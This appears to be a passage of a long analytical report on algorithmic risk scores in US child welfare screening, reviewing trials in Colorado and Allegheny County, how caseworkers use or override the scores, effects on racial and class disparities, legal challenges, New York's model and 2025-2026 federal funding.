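
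A larger gap in investigations could still be justified if it protected more children. To examine this, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to children for whom following the score would have led to a different decision from the team's. The next table illustrates their method with invented numbers, which reflect the finding that teams without the tool were about equally likely to investigate families with high and low scores.

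| Per 1,000 children (invented) | Score would investigate | Score would close |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 90: use the actual outcome | 210: assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team closed | 210: subtract an assumed benefit of a visit | 490: use the actual outcome |

In this example, the score would reverse the team's decision for 420 of the 1,000 children. The assumption in the top right cell favours the score, since some of those children probably benefited from the visit. For the bottom left cell, nobody knows how much a visit would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of benefits:

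harm after a visit = the larger of (actual harm − assumed benefit) and the lowest possible harm

The result is an upper bound on how well the score could have done alone. Teams with the score did slightly better than this bound for any assumed benefit of a visit below one standard deviation, though the difference was not statistically significant. One standard deviation is already about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The researchers also found no sign that the additional investigations of Hispanic and low-income children would have reduced harm more than the teams' own decisions did. They conclude that the larger gaps may not have been warranted. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a visit helps every child by the same amount.

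The same data bear on whether an agency should add a default like Allegheny's. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and whose referrals the team closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1. Automatically investigating every child with a score of 20 might therefore have prevented considerable harm without the tool, but teams that could see the score had already found most of the children in danger. The difference between the two figures is only suggestive (p = 0.070).

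### The Douglas County trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the other trial, which tested a similar tool in Douglas County. The trial began in February 2019 and was meant to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers. The model uses 460 pieces of information and was trained on records from other counties around Denver. Its score was also advisory.

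In this trial, researchers randomly assigned the days on which each team could see scores, so a team could see them for either all or none of the referrals it discussed at a meeting. This has an advantage over assigning by household, as Grimon and Mills did. In their trial, the same workers could see scores for some families but not others on the same morning, and might have applied what they learned from one group to the other. Grimon and Mills found no evidence of this, though their test was imprecise.

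The disadvantage appears when someone reports a family again. The new referral may go to a team with a different assignment. If each meeting has an even chance of including the score, the chance that a family reported n times will have its score seen at least once is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

The chance that a family has been scored at least once is 50 percent after one referral, 75 percent after two and 88 percent after three. A family that starts without a score therefore becomes more likely to get one with each new referral. If that family's child enters foster care a year later, researchers cannot attribute the removal to decisions made without the tool. The families with the most referrals, who are often at greatest risk, are also the most likely to have been in both groups.

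Fitzpatrick and co-authors set out to study whether the tool affected decisions to investigate, later referrals, foster care placement and the time teams needed. Grimon and Mills report that these researchers found a small reduction in discussion time and some change in investigation rates. But disruption from Covid-19 and the method of assignment left the trial with too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the trial, cite a 2025 version of the results and describe the tool's effect as "unexpectedly modest". Their transcripts of team discussions suggest that workers rarely changed a decision to match the score.

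The Douglas County trial therefore gives no usable estimate of the effect on foster care by race or class, but it is a reason for caution about the larger benefits in the other county. Both trials used an advisory score in a county where teams make the decisions. The trial in the other county found a sizeable fall in hospital visits, while the Douglas County trial found only small changes in what workers did. The Douglas County trial had no comparable hospital results, so the two do not contradict each other, but no other trial has yet confirmed the health benefits.

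### How far the results apply to Allegheny

Black children made up 3.6 percent of the children in the trial by Grimon and Mills, while about half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child. Colorado workers may have had less experience with Black families and relied more on stereotypes. If so, a score would correct more of their mistakes than it would in Allegheny. The few Black families in the trial may also have had unusual cases. A larger trial in a similar county could distinguish between these explanations, but only a trial in a county with many Black families would show how workers there respond.

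The racial gap in investigations narrowed most among the highest-scoring children in Allegheny, to whom the default applied, but among low-scoring children in Colorado, which had no default. An advisory score may mainly help workers feel able to close referrals they would otherwise have investigated out of caution, while a default requires them to justify not investigating a high-scoring family.

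This difference affects which families bear the burden of narrowing the gap. If the Colorado estimates are right, the gap closed because teams investigated fewer Black children, not because they investigated many more white children. That avoids the objection critics raised in Allegheny. But it also means the Colorado trial cannot support Allegheny's default of investigating high-scoring families, and it provides no evidence that the score narrowed Allegheny's removal gap.

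## How workers use the score and whether it makes them more consistent

Allegheny County introduced its score partly to make hotline decisions more consistent. Workers who judge the same case without a score often disagree, so a family's chance of being investigated can depend on who answers the phone. A score gives every screener the same summary of the family's records, but it makes their decisions more alike only if they respond to it similarly. Two studies have tested for this in Allegheny and reached different conclusions. Other researchers have found that workers often set aside a score they disagree with.

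### Two tests of consistency

The Stanford evaluation of the tool's early years, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in 2019, was the first to test whether screeners became more consistent. Only 11 screeners had handled enough referrals before and after the launch to compare. Seven sent a larger share of children to investigation afterwards, and four sent a smaller share. The differences between screeners shrank somewhat for both Black and white children, but the evaluators could not rule out chance and detected no gain in consistency.

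The test was weak because it included only 11 screeners. With that number, a standard comparison of variances reaches statistical significance only if the variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls by nearly three quarters. The department suggested two reasons why the tool might not have made screeners more consistent. First, before the launch, screeners mainly collected information and supervisors made the decisions. Afterwards, screeners also made recommendations, which gave their individual habits more influence. Second, staff often departed from the tool's default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they investigated only 61 percent of the referrals that qualified for "mandatory" investigation.

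The second test showed a large change. Rittenhouse and colleagues took the 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls in each period and calculated each screener's gap between the share of Black referrals and the share of white referrals sent to investigation. Several screeners had very large gaps before the launch. The variance in the gap across screeners was 4.7 times as large before the launch as afterwards, so the standard deviation fell by more than half. With 29 screeners, a ratio of about 2.1 would have been statistically significant.

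Both results can be right, because the first test measured how often each screener investigated, and the second measured how differently each screener treated Black and white referrals. If every screener had the same 10-point racial gap, but some investigated 30 percent of families and others 60 percent, the second test would show perfect consistency even though a family's chance of an investigation would depend heavily on the screener.

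### Chance differences between screeners

Part of the variation in the second test comes from chance. A screener who treats everyone alike will still have a racial gap over a small number of calls, because some callers happen to describe more serious situations. If each screener investigates a share p of referrals, the expected variance is roughly

variance of observed gaps = variance of true gaps + p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂

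where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of Black and white referrals each screener handled. For a screener with the minimum of 20 calls, ten for each race, who investigates 45 percent of them, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 22 points.

In the next table, the screeners' true gaps vary by the same amount in both periods, and only the number of calls changes.

| Invented example (points) | 50 calls per screener | 400 calls per screener |
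|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true gaps | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation from chance | 14.1 | 5.0 |
| Standard deviation of observed gaps | 14.9 | 7.1 |

The first variance is about 4.5 times the second, close to the ratio in Allegheny, although no screener has changed. Rittenhouse and colleagues report the minimum number of calls per screener but not the actual numbers, so it is unclear whether chance made the change look larger or smaller than it was. The period before the launch was about twice as long, so many screeners may have handled more calls in it. In that case, the true gaps converged by more than the ratio suggests. But screeners hired shortly before the launch would have had few calls in the earlier period, and a few extreme gaps can greatly increase a variance. A better test would estimate the variance due to chance in each period and subtract it. Without that test,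 the result is only suggestive evidence that the tool moderated the decisions of the screeners with the largest gaps.

Even if screeners' decisions did converge, that would not show that they had become fairer or more accurate. Suppose half of screeners have a racial gap of 0 points and the other half a gap of 20 points, although the families they deal with are equally at risk. If they all moved to 20, they would be perfectly consistent, but Black families would be worse off. Screeners could also agree and still overlook the children in most danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues accept that more consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, and use separate estimates of missed cases and needless investigations to argue that decisions improved.

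Screeners do not necessarily become more consistent with one another when their decisions match the scores more closely. If one screener starts to follow every default and another continues to ignore them, decisions will match the scores better on average, but the two screeners will differ more. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool they studied in a western US county reduced inconsistent decisions, but their main evidence is a small improvement in the match between predicted risk and the type of investigation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely to investigate, even after controlling for the score and other features of the case, so two families with the same score could get different decisions depending on who handled the call.

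### What workers say about the score

Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, made soon after the county introduced its score. The meetings covered 207 referrals. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each, reviewing the family's history and the new report before discussing what to do. Under the county's procedure, teams with access to the tool looked at the score only after this discussion and then made a final decision.

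Workers welcomed scores that agreed with their own judgment, and the researchers never saw anyone question such a score. Workers had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score were likely to enter foster care. Teams could have used this percentage to choose a cut-off, but they discussed only the score.

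When a score contradicted their judgement, workers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to a single factor, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked facts they knew. One team closed a referral about suspected neglect despite a score of 19. A worker pointed out that nobody had described the child as malnourished, and that the child had soap and had eventually got home from school. Teams closed four other referrals because the family was already in contact with a social worker or the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

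Some of these objections were reasonable, since the score does not reflect the new allegation. But workers also wrongly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score. The Douglas County model uses records of public benefits rather than criminal records. A worker who attributes a high score to a criminal record could therefore miss that the family's use of benefits may have contributed to it.

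The researchers found only two referrals in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned to close the referral but took further action after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other. They also found no significant association between scores and decisions to investigate. This is weak evidence that no association exists, because the 95 percent confidence interval includes an increase of about 80 percent in the odds of an investigation for every 10-point rise in the score.

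Transcripts can't show whether a score influenced someone who said nothing about it. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and they had little experience with the tool. Still, the transcripts record real decisions as they were made, not later recollections, and they give little support to the fear that staff will defer to a computer. The researchers also did not find workers resisting the tool on principle. Workers consulted the score as instructed and mostly kept to the decision they had already made.

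### When the software showed the wrong score

An earlier study examined how Allegheny's screeners responded to incorrect scores. After the launch, a software fault caused some of the model's inputs to appear as zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals that screeners were free to investigate or close, and compared them with the scores screeners had seen.

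Most scoring errors were small, but some wrongly triggered the county's default to investigate or prevented it from applying. Screeners investigated 66 percent of all referrals shown as mandatory investigations, but only 57 percent of those shown that way by mistake. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. After an investigation, the county accepted for services more than half of the referrals whose displayed score was too low, but only 15 percent of the others in that range.

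Screeners could have made these decisions without suspecting a fault, because they could still read the correct records in the county's database and had learned to make decisions before the score existed. The comparison may exaggerate their skill, because some records had changed by the time the researchers recalculated the scores. If an investigation added information about the adults in a family, the new score could be higher because the screener had decided to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

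Haim and Vaithianathan cite this study and a 2022 study of workers' practices by Anna Kawakami and colleagues among research that stresses the need to leave the final decision to workers. The Allegheny fault supports this view for errors that workers can check against the records. It supports the view less for flaws in the model's design, such as a biased target outcome, because those would remain even if every record were correct.

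### How a few changed decisions can narrow a gap

Even if the score seldom changes workers' decisions, it can still produce the effects on disparities that other studies have measured. Suppose screeners receive 1,000 Black and 1,000 white referrals. If they investigate 33 fewer Black referrals and the same number of white ones, fewer than 2 percent of their decisions change, but the racial gap narrows by 3.3 points, as it did in Allegheny. If about half of the referrals in the Douglas County transcripts came with a score, the two changed decisions there were also about 2 percent of the total. But so few changes can narrow a gap this much only if nearly all of them narrow it. Both of the Douglas County changes led to more scrutiny of a family, and Eiermann and colleagues do not report the families' race.

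A default probably changes more decisions than advice does. Among Allegheny referrals whose correct score qualified for the default, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the launch to 71 percent after, while the rate for all referrals stayed at about 45 percent. Under a default, a screener who disagrees with the score has to persuade a supervisor, whereas a team in Douglas County, where the score was advisory, could find reasons to discount a score of 19 and close the referral.

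However, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated these high-risk referrals about equally often whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was far too low to trigger the default. If the default had caused the whole rise, the investigation rate should have been lower where the fault kept the default from being triggered. The tool's introduction may have led screeners to read family histories more carefully, or the later changes to the records may have distorted the comparison.

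The way a tool presents its scores may matter as well. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a tool that had no default but coloured each score from green to red. They compared families just above and just below each colour boundary, who should have been at nearly the same risk. Teams investigated families just above the boundary between orange and red more often than those just below it. Most of the other boundaries had no effect, but at the lowest one, teams unexpectedly investigated the families just above it less often.

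The response to red scores is consistent with how Douglas County workers paid attention to extreme scores. In the Northampton County trial by Baron and colleagues, the score also changed decisions mainly at the top of the scale. Eiermann (2024), however, reported that maltreatment findings fell mostly among children at relatively low risk. Because effects can differ by risk level, an average across all families can hide most of a score's effect.

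A score may also influence decisions by changing what a team talks about. In the other Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that teams with access to the score paid more attention to information it left out. A worker on such a team might truthfully say that the score had not changed the decision. In Douglas County, teams discussed the family before they saw the score, so it had less chance to change the discussion. That may be one reason the effects there were smaller.

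The influence of advice may also fade. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, teams consulted the score more often over time, but it affected their decisions less. The researchers suggest that workers had either learned from the score or learned to disregard it. In Allegheny, the narrowing of the racial gap lasted best among the highest-scoring referrals, where investigation was the default. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring referrals by default unless the team gives reasons not to. This would make the score harder to ignore, so any bias in it would also have more influence on decisions.

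The abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the launch, but the researchers could not tell the two apart in the earlier period because the time stamps were unreliable. Differences between morning and afternoon referrals could therefore explain some of the effects they attribute to the score.

### Overrides by race and class

Workers could make exceptions to a default more often for some groups than for others, even if the default applies to everyone with the same score. Allegheny's screeners can often learn a child's race from the caller's description or the county's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, which helped widen the racial gap in incarceration.

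They found no such pattern in Allegheny. Among referrals that qualified for the default, investigation rates rose after the launch for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. Adjusted figures in the later evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also suggest that staff made exceptions at almost the same rate for both races.

The estimates from Rittenhouse and colleagues leave a somewhat larger difference. They imply that, among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, screeners were still about 3 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black referral after the launch, though the default did not cover all of these referrals. Cheng and colleagues found larger racial differences in how often workers departed from the score, but they compared workers' decisions with a simulated rule, not the county's actual default.

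Any racial difference in actual exceptions to Allegheny's default therefore appears to be small. But similar rates do not prove that the exceptions were fair, because staff could still be wrong more often about one group.

The best evidence on class comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compared neighbourhoods by the share of households below the poverty level. Among referrals that qualified for the default, screeners investigated at similar rates in poorer and richer neighbourhoods, both before and after the launch. This doesn't suggest that better-off families received more exceptions, though neighbourhood poverty is only a rough guide to a family's income. The default may still have affected poor families more if a larger share of them had scores high enough to trigger it.

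There is very little evidence on how workers' use of a score affects foster care placement. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, 0.36 percent of children whose team consulted the score entered care within 75 days, compared with 0.13 percent of other children. These percentages represent only about 16 and 10 children, and teams may have been more likely to consult the score when a referral worried them. Within two years, 2.1 and 1.7 percent had entered care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not break these removals down by race or income.

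## What families, investigators and governments have reported and decided

Parents and their lawyers often suspect that a score contributed to a child's removal. Checking this would require comparing the score, the screener's reasons and the court record, and nobody outside the agencies appears to have done so. Governments have therefore had little evidence about how the tools affect removals when deciding whether to use them. Some have dropped their tools, while the US federal government began funding new ones in 2026.

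### Scores that families cannot see

In *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns*, the Associated Press (2022) examined the Allegheny tool and similar ones elsewhere. Its figures on race came from Cheng and colleagues' simulation. The reporters could not identify any family that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, or any case that had ended in foster care, because family courts close their hearings and seal their records. The story therefore provides stronger evidence of secrecy in these cases than of the tool's effects.

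Allegheny County does not tell parents or their lawyers the score. Erin Dalton, then director of its Department of Human Services, feared that disclosure would discourage people from seeking services. Her concern would make sense if parents believed that using services could raise their score, and the ACLU found that a record of public behavioural health care can raise it. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the call screeners, said that people with more involvement in public systems would score higher than white middle-class people, but he was not commenting on whether those scores were wrong.

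Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, said they would share risk scores with families on request, and a manager in nearby Larimer County called withholding them unethical. But an ACLU lawyer told ABA Journal that the ACLU knew of no agency that gave scores to parents under investigation or their lawyers (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*).

The developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, say they publish the inputs and methods for every model that an agency fully adopts. Researchers can then examine the model, but parents still cannot check whether the county's records about their family are correct. Screeners in Allegheny saw wrong scores for more than two years because of a software fault, which is a good reason to want such a check.

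Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, recalls hearing a social worker discuss a mother's risk score in court around 2018, in a case that led to foster care. County officials said they could not imagine how a score would end up in court. If Frank is right, at least one score reached people who were deciding whether to remove a child, which the county's system is supposed to prevent. A single recollection cannot show how often this happened or whether the score affected a judge.

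### The Hackney case and the Justice Department

Frank also represents Andrew Hackney, whose case the Associated Press described in *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*. In 2021, during a baby formula shortage, Andrew and Lauren Hackney's infant daughter began refusing her bottles. On a doctor's advice, they took her to hospital, where staff found her dehydrated and malnourished. She recovered, but the county took her into foster care. Lauren has an attention disorder that affects her memory, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. They wondered whether the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities. In 2023, their daughter was still in foster care and struggling to eat, and was diagnosed with a disorder that can affect the sense of taste.

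According to Frank, the couple's lawyer, the parents said a caseworker had told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers never see the score, and it declined to discuss the case.

Even a high score would not prove that the tool caused this removal. Screeners would probably have investigated a report of a malnourished baby without the tool, and the agency needed a court order to keep her. The case still shows that parents who suspect discrimination have no practical way to test their suspicion.

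The tool has at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, and receipt of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that goes mostly to low-income people with disabilities. The county says it has sometimes removed disability-related inputs. It also says these inputs are "predictive of the outcomes", but the outcome being predicted is removal. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, says there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children more often. If she is right and agencies remove disabled parents' children more readily, a disability record could predict removal even though it doesn't predict harm.

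Federal civil rights lawyers took an interest in late 2022, the Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). The story relied on three anonymous sources, two of whom said the lawyers had urged them to file formal complaints. Frank filed a complaint for the Hackneys and filed or helped with two others, about mental illness and recovery from addiction. She told ABA Journal that the Justice Department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

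No outcome of the investigation appears to be public. The advocacy group NCCPR (2025) described it as still under way in May 2025. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, published in June 2026, mentions the department's scrutiny but no result. Allegheny County still describes the tool as in use. If the investigation ended without an announcement, that would not show whether the tool discriminates.

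### Disability law and race law

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local governments from discriminating on the basis of disability. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the law therefore prohibits screening tools that single out disabled people. Putnam-Hornstein replies that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or computer, includes parents' mental health and substance use. Her reply suggests that dropping the algorithm would not solve the problem, but it does not show that the practice is lawful.

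Claims about race face more obstacles. Most of these tools leave race out, so a complaint would usually allege disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers agencies that receive federal money. Since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*, private individuals can sue under it only for intentional discrimination and must rely on federal agencies to pursue disparate impact. In April 2025, an executive order directed those agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. A racial gap in scores is therefore much less likely to lead to federal action than it was when the Allegheny inquiry began.

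### New York City's model

New York City's child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has used a risk model since 2018 to score families already under investigation. Few people outside the agency knew how it worked until The Markup published *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which drew on the agency's internal audit. The model's 279 variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child.

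New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) can review only 200 to 300 cases a month and uses an algorithm's risk score to choose them. A senior specialist may then tell investigators to interview more people or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS does not tell the family, their lawyer or the caseworker that the algorithm flagged the case.

Unlike Allegheny's model, ACS's model predicts severe harm to a child, using cases from 2013 and 2014. This target is closer to what the agency wants to prevent, but severe harm is rare, so most flags are wrong. In an invented example, 250 of 50,000 investigated children will be severely harmed, and the agency flags 3,000 children, including 125 of the 250. That is about eight times as many as random selection would find, but 96 percent of the flags are still wrong. In its own audit, ACS acknowledges that the model's predictions are more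 likely to be wrong than right.

The audit also found that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" and that geographic variables might partly stand in for race. It still concluded that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one. The model could improve on those criteria and still score one group too high.

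Black families in New York City are reported to ACS at seven times the rate of white families and are 13 times as likely to have a child removed. If the two figures are comparable, a reported Black family is nearly twice as likely as a reported white family to have a child removed. These figures describe the whole system, not the model's effect on it. ACS has not studied whether its extra reviews affect removals, and a spokeswoman said an experiment to test this was not feasible, but Northampton County ran a similar one. Because New York can review so few cases, it could also compare families just above the cut-off with families just below it.

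City law requires agencies to list their automated tools each year, which is how ACS first disclosed this one. The entries are brief. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require a civil rights audit before an agency adopts such a tool, and would let people learn that it was used on them and contest the decision.

ACS has continued to add models. Washington counted a rise from two to five, and *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a 2026 Defector opinion piece, reports six. One forecasts caseloads by area. Another predicts which families will become homeless, to help the agency decide which families get priority for 100 housing vouchers. If its predictions are accurate, this model will bring poorer families more help rather than more scrutiny, though there are far too few vouchers.

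### What parents' accounts can establish

Karlena Hamblin, one of the parents who spoke to The Markup, grew up in foster care. Her son was placed in foster care in 2017, after she had sought psychiatric treatment, and the agency began planning for her daughter before the baby was born. Hamblin believes that her history counts against her, and several parts of it resemble the model's inputs. But her son was removed before the model existed, and she will probably never learn whether it flagged her daughter. Another parent, Jasmine Mitchell, was investigated twice, and ACS deemed both cases unfounded. The calls that led to those investigations could still count in a future score, so her complaint that the record never goes away is well supported.

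The 12 Black parents whom Washington interviewed said they felt the effects of New York's model in mandatory services and in their dealings with caseworkers. Several said being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing. Since ACS does not tell families when the original model flags them, it is unclear how parents could tell its effects from those of an ordinary investigation. Some may have been describing a different model.

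In 2022, Logan Stapleton and colleagues published *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, based on seven workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that risk models would repeat or worsen existing problems. They suggested other ways to use data to support families, and some alternatives that needed no new technology. Workshops like these can uncover harms that an agency never measures, such as a parent's fear of asking for help. Because the participants were not a random sample, the workshops cannot show how common those harms are. They also cannot show whether a risk score made them worse.

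### Why some governments dropped their tools

Critics often list abandoned tools together as evidence of bias, but governments gave different reasons for dropping them.

| Place | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Dropped its tool in 2017 | Poor predictions |
| Oregon | Dropped its hotline tool in 2022 | Concern about racial equity |
| California | Stopped a state project after about three years | No expected gain in safety, and a risk of more bias |
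| Los Angeles County | Adopted its tool permanently in 2024 | No increase in racial bias found during a pilot |

Illinois used Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, the main tool in Eiermann's study of 121 counties. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says* (2017) that the tool had rated more than 4,000 children as having at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury, but had failed to flag some children who later died. The director of the state's child welfare agency said the tool did not seem to be predicting much. These failures of accuracy do not show whether the errors fell more heavily on Black or poor families.

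Oregon modelled its hotline tool on Allegheny's but included the child's race and applied a "fairness correction" to reduce bias. Some economists favour using race in this way. The state dropped the tool, citing equity concerns, about two months after the Associated Press published its 2022 investigation. No published test appears to show that Oregon's tool widened a gap, so the decision is evidence only that the state was concerned about bias. In December 2025, StateScoop still listed Oregon among the places using predictive models.

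According to The Markup, a California state report concluded that a proposed hotline tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias. A state spokesman had earlier told the Associated Press that work stopped because of findings about racial equity. The state never put the tool into general use, so the finding on bias was a prediction.

Los Angeles County introduced a tool that flags cases already under investigation. In the first months of its pilot in Lancaster, nearly half of the investigations it flagged involved Black children, who made up 22 percent of the city's children. This comparison overstates the tool's contribution to the disparity if Black children were already over-represented among investigations. The county later reported no increase in racial bias, but it was assessing its own programme.

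New Zealand abandoned an earlier model by Vaithianathan and colleagues because the head of the Ministry of Social Development objected to the project itself, writing, "These are children, not lab rats."

### Whether biased workers are the right comparison

Most researchers study whether using a score leads to more equal treatment of families than workers' judgment alone. In *Torn Apart* (2022), Dorothy Roberts, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that child welfare agencies police Black families, and calls for abolishing the system and supporting families directly. On this view, being less biased than workers is the wrong standard for judging a tool.

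In a hypothetical example, an agency investigates 50 percent of reported Black families and 40 percent of reported white families. If the groups are the same size, a risk score that moves both rates to 45 percent removes the gap without changing the total number of investigations. Halving both rates instead, to 25 and 20 percent, would leave a gap, but the agency would investigate half as many Black families as it did originally. Someone who thinks most investigations are harmful would prefer the second policy, although the first might look better in a study of disparities.

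Critics have some evidence that New York investigates too many families. According to Defector, 75 percent of ACS cases in 2023 alleged only neglect, and the agency did not substantiate almost 80 percent of its cases. Legal Aid Society lawyers estimate that nearly half of the city's Black children will face an investigation by age 18, and they argue that unnecessary investigations violate families' constitutional rights (Gothamist, *'Deeply traumatic': Report finds NYC's child welfare agency is broken for families*, 2025). But an unsubstantiated report can still involve a child in danger, so these figures do not show how many investigations were unnecessary.

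Supporters reply that agencies have to choose which reports to investigate. Dalton told the Associated Press that Allegheny's workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 decisions a year with such imperfect information. An agency that halved its investigations would still have to choose which ones to keep, and bad choices would then leave more endangered children without a visit. The Legal Aid lawyers themselves blame part of New York's problem on the state's failure to screen calls properly, a task hotline scores are meant to help with.

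Poor and Black children also suffer harm that agencies miss. If they are in greater danger on average, as Putnam-Hornstein and others argue, they have the most to lose when an agency overlooks a report. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) asks whether pressure to avoid reinforcing racial disparities will make the tools less effective at finding children at high risk.

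This reply is persuasive about the need to set priorities, but it relies on the assumption that investigations help. Kiara Harris, a New York mother who came to the agency's attention because of domestic violence, told Defector that she had hoped for nappies and other necessities. Instead, she got frequent unannounced visits, which she compared to living with her abuser. But hospital visits fell in the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, which suggests that well-chosen investigations can protect children.

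An agency could also use a score to investigate fewer families, if the low-scoring referrals it closed outnumbered the high-scoring ones it added. Allegheny has not done this. Putnam-Hornstein acknowledged in 2021 that the county's overall rate of investigation had "remained totally flat" since it adopted the tool. The tool changed which families the county investigated, but that kind of improvement is beside the point in Roberts's argument.

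### Federal support in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Fostering the Future for American Children and Families, which directs the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics. ACF, the federal agency that oversees child welfare funding, held a roundtable on risk models that December. Representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended, according to StateScoop, but only four of the states represented had counties that used the models. A later ACF announcement mistakenly dates the roundtable to 2024, but StateScoop reported on it in December 2025, and ACF's own brief gives the same date.

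The ACF brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, published in March 2026, describes automated models as more accurate and more consistent than the forms workers fill in by hand. It cites findings from randomised trials and other studies that the tools have "the potential to" improve safety and reduce disparities.

The word "potential" matters because neither the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills nor the Northampton trial showed that scores reduce racial disparities overall. The best evidence of a reduction comes from Allegheny's investigations, where a default accompanied the score. The claim about consistency is also uncertain because the two tests in Allegheny produced conflicting results.

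Much of the favourable evidence also involves the same two developers, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. They took part in the 2026 Allegheny study and worked on the Northampton project. They also lead the wider research programme that includes the Colorado trial, as Grimon and Mills disclose. The results may still be right, but agencies that buy or build other models may not get the same ones. In 2022 the county also gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the developers found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations.

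Advocates make stronger claims than ACF. In *Recognize*, a report for the Center for Safe and Stable Futures, Brodsky (2026) states that evaluations in Allegheny and Colorado found reduced racial disparities, and describes the Allegheny evaluations as independent. The Stanford evaluations were independent, but the study that found the clearest reduction was not. The claim about Colorado is stronger than the trial supports. Brodsky also reports that Los Angeles County's tool was associated with a 23 percent fall in child deaths and near-deaths. These events are rare, so their number can change considerably by chance, and an association does not show that the tool prevented any of them. The Center lists both the 23 percent fall and reduced racial disparities in a handout filed with North Carolina's legislature.

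Opponents of predictive risk models include the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF argues that New York's tool can subject families to closer scrutiny without proper justification or oversight. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, said in Route Fifty that the models are useful but won't fix poor decisions in an understaffed field.

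In May 2026, ACF (2026) offered $6 million for agencies to pilot predictive analytics. It chose ten recipients in August: Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year project starting on 30 September, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Alex Adams, who leads ACF, said all the projects would support decisions, not make them. Any state can also ask the federal government to pay half of certain costs of a risk model, so adoption could spread well beyond the ten.

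Some of the projects will differ from Allegheny's score. Indiana is building an algorithm to match foster children with families, as Focal News reported in *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). It would affect where children live after removal, not whether the agency removes them. Nebraska plans a statewide system covering cases from early signs of risk to reunification, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026).

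The grants may do little to settle the dispute about race. In its funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF asks applicants to show experience with equity and with reducing bias in models. But it also bars recipients, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies could reasonably wonder whether they can use the grant to test whether their models widen the racial gap in removals. ACF requires agencies to monitor their models by reviewing the weights and risk thresholds, but the requirement does not mention results by race or income.
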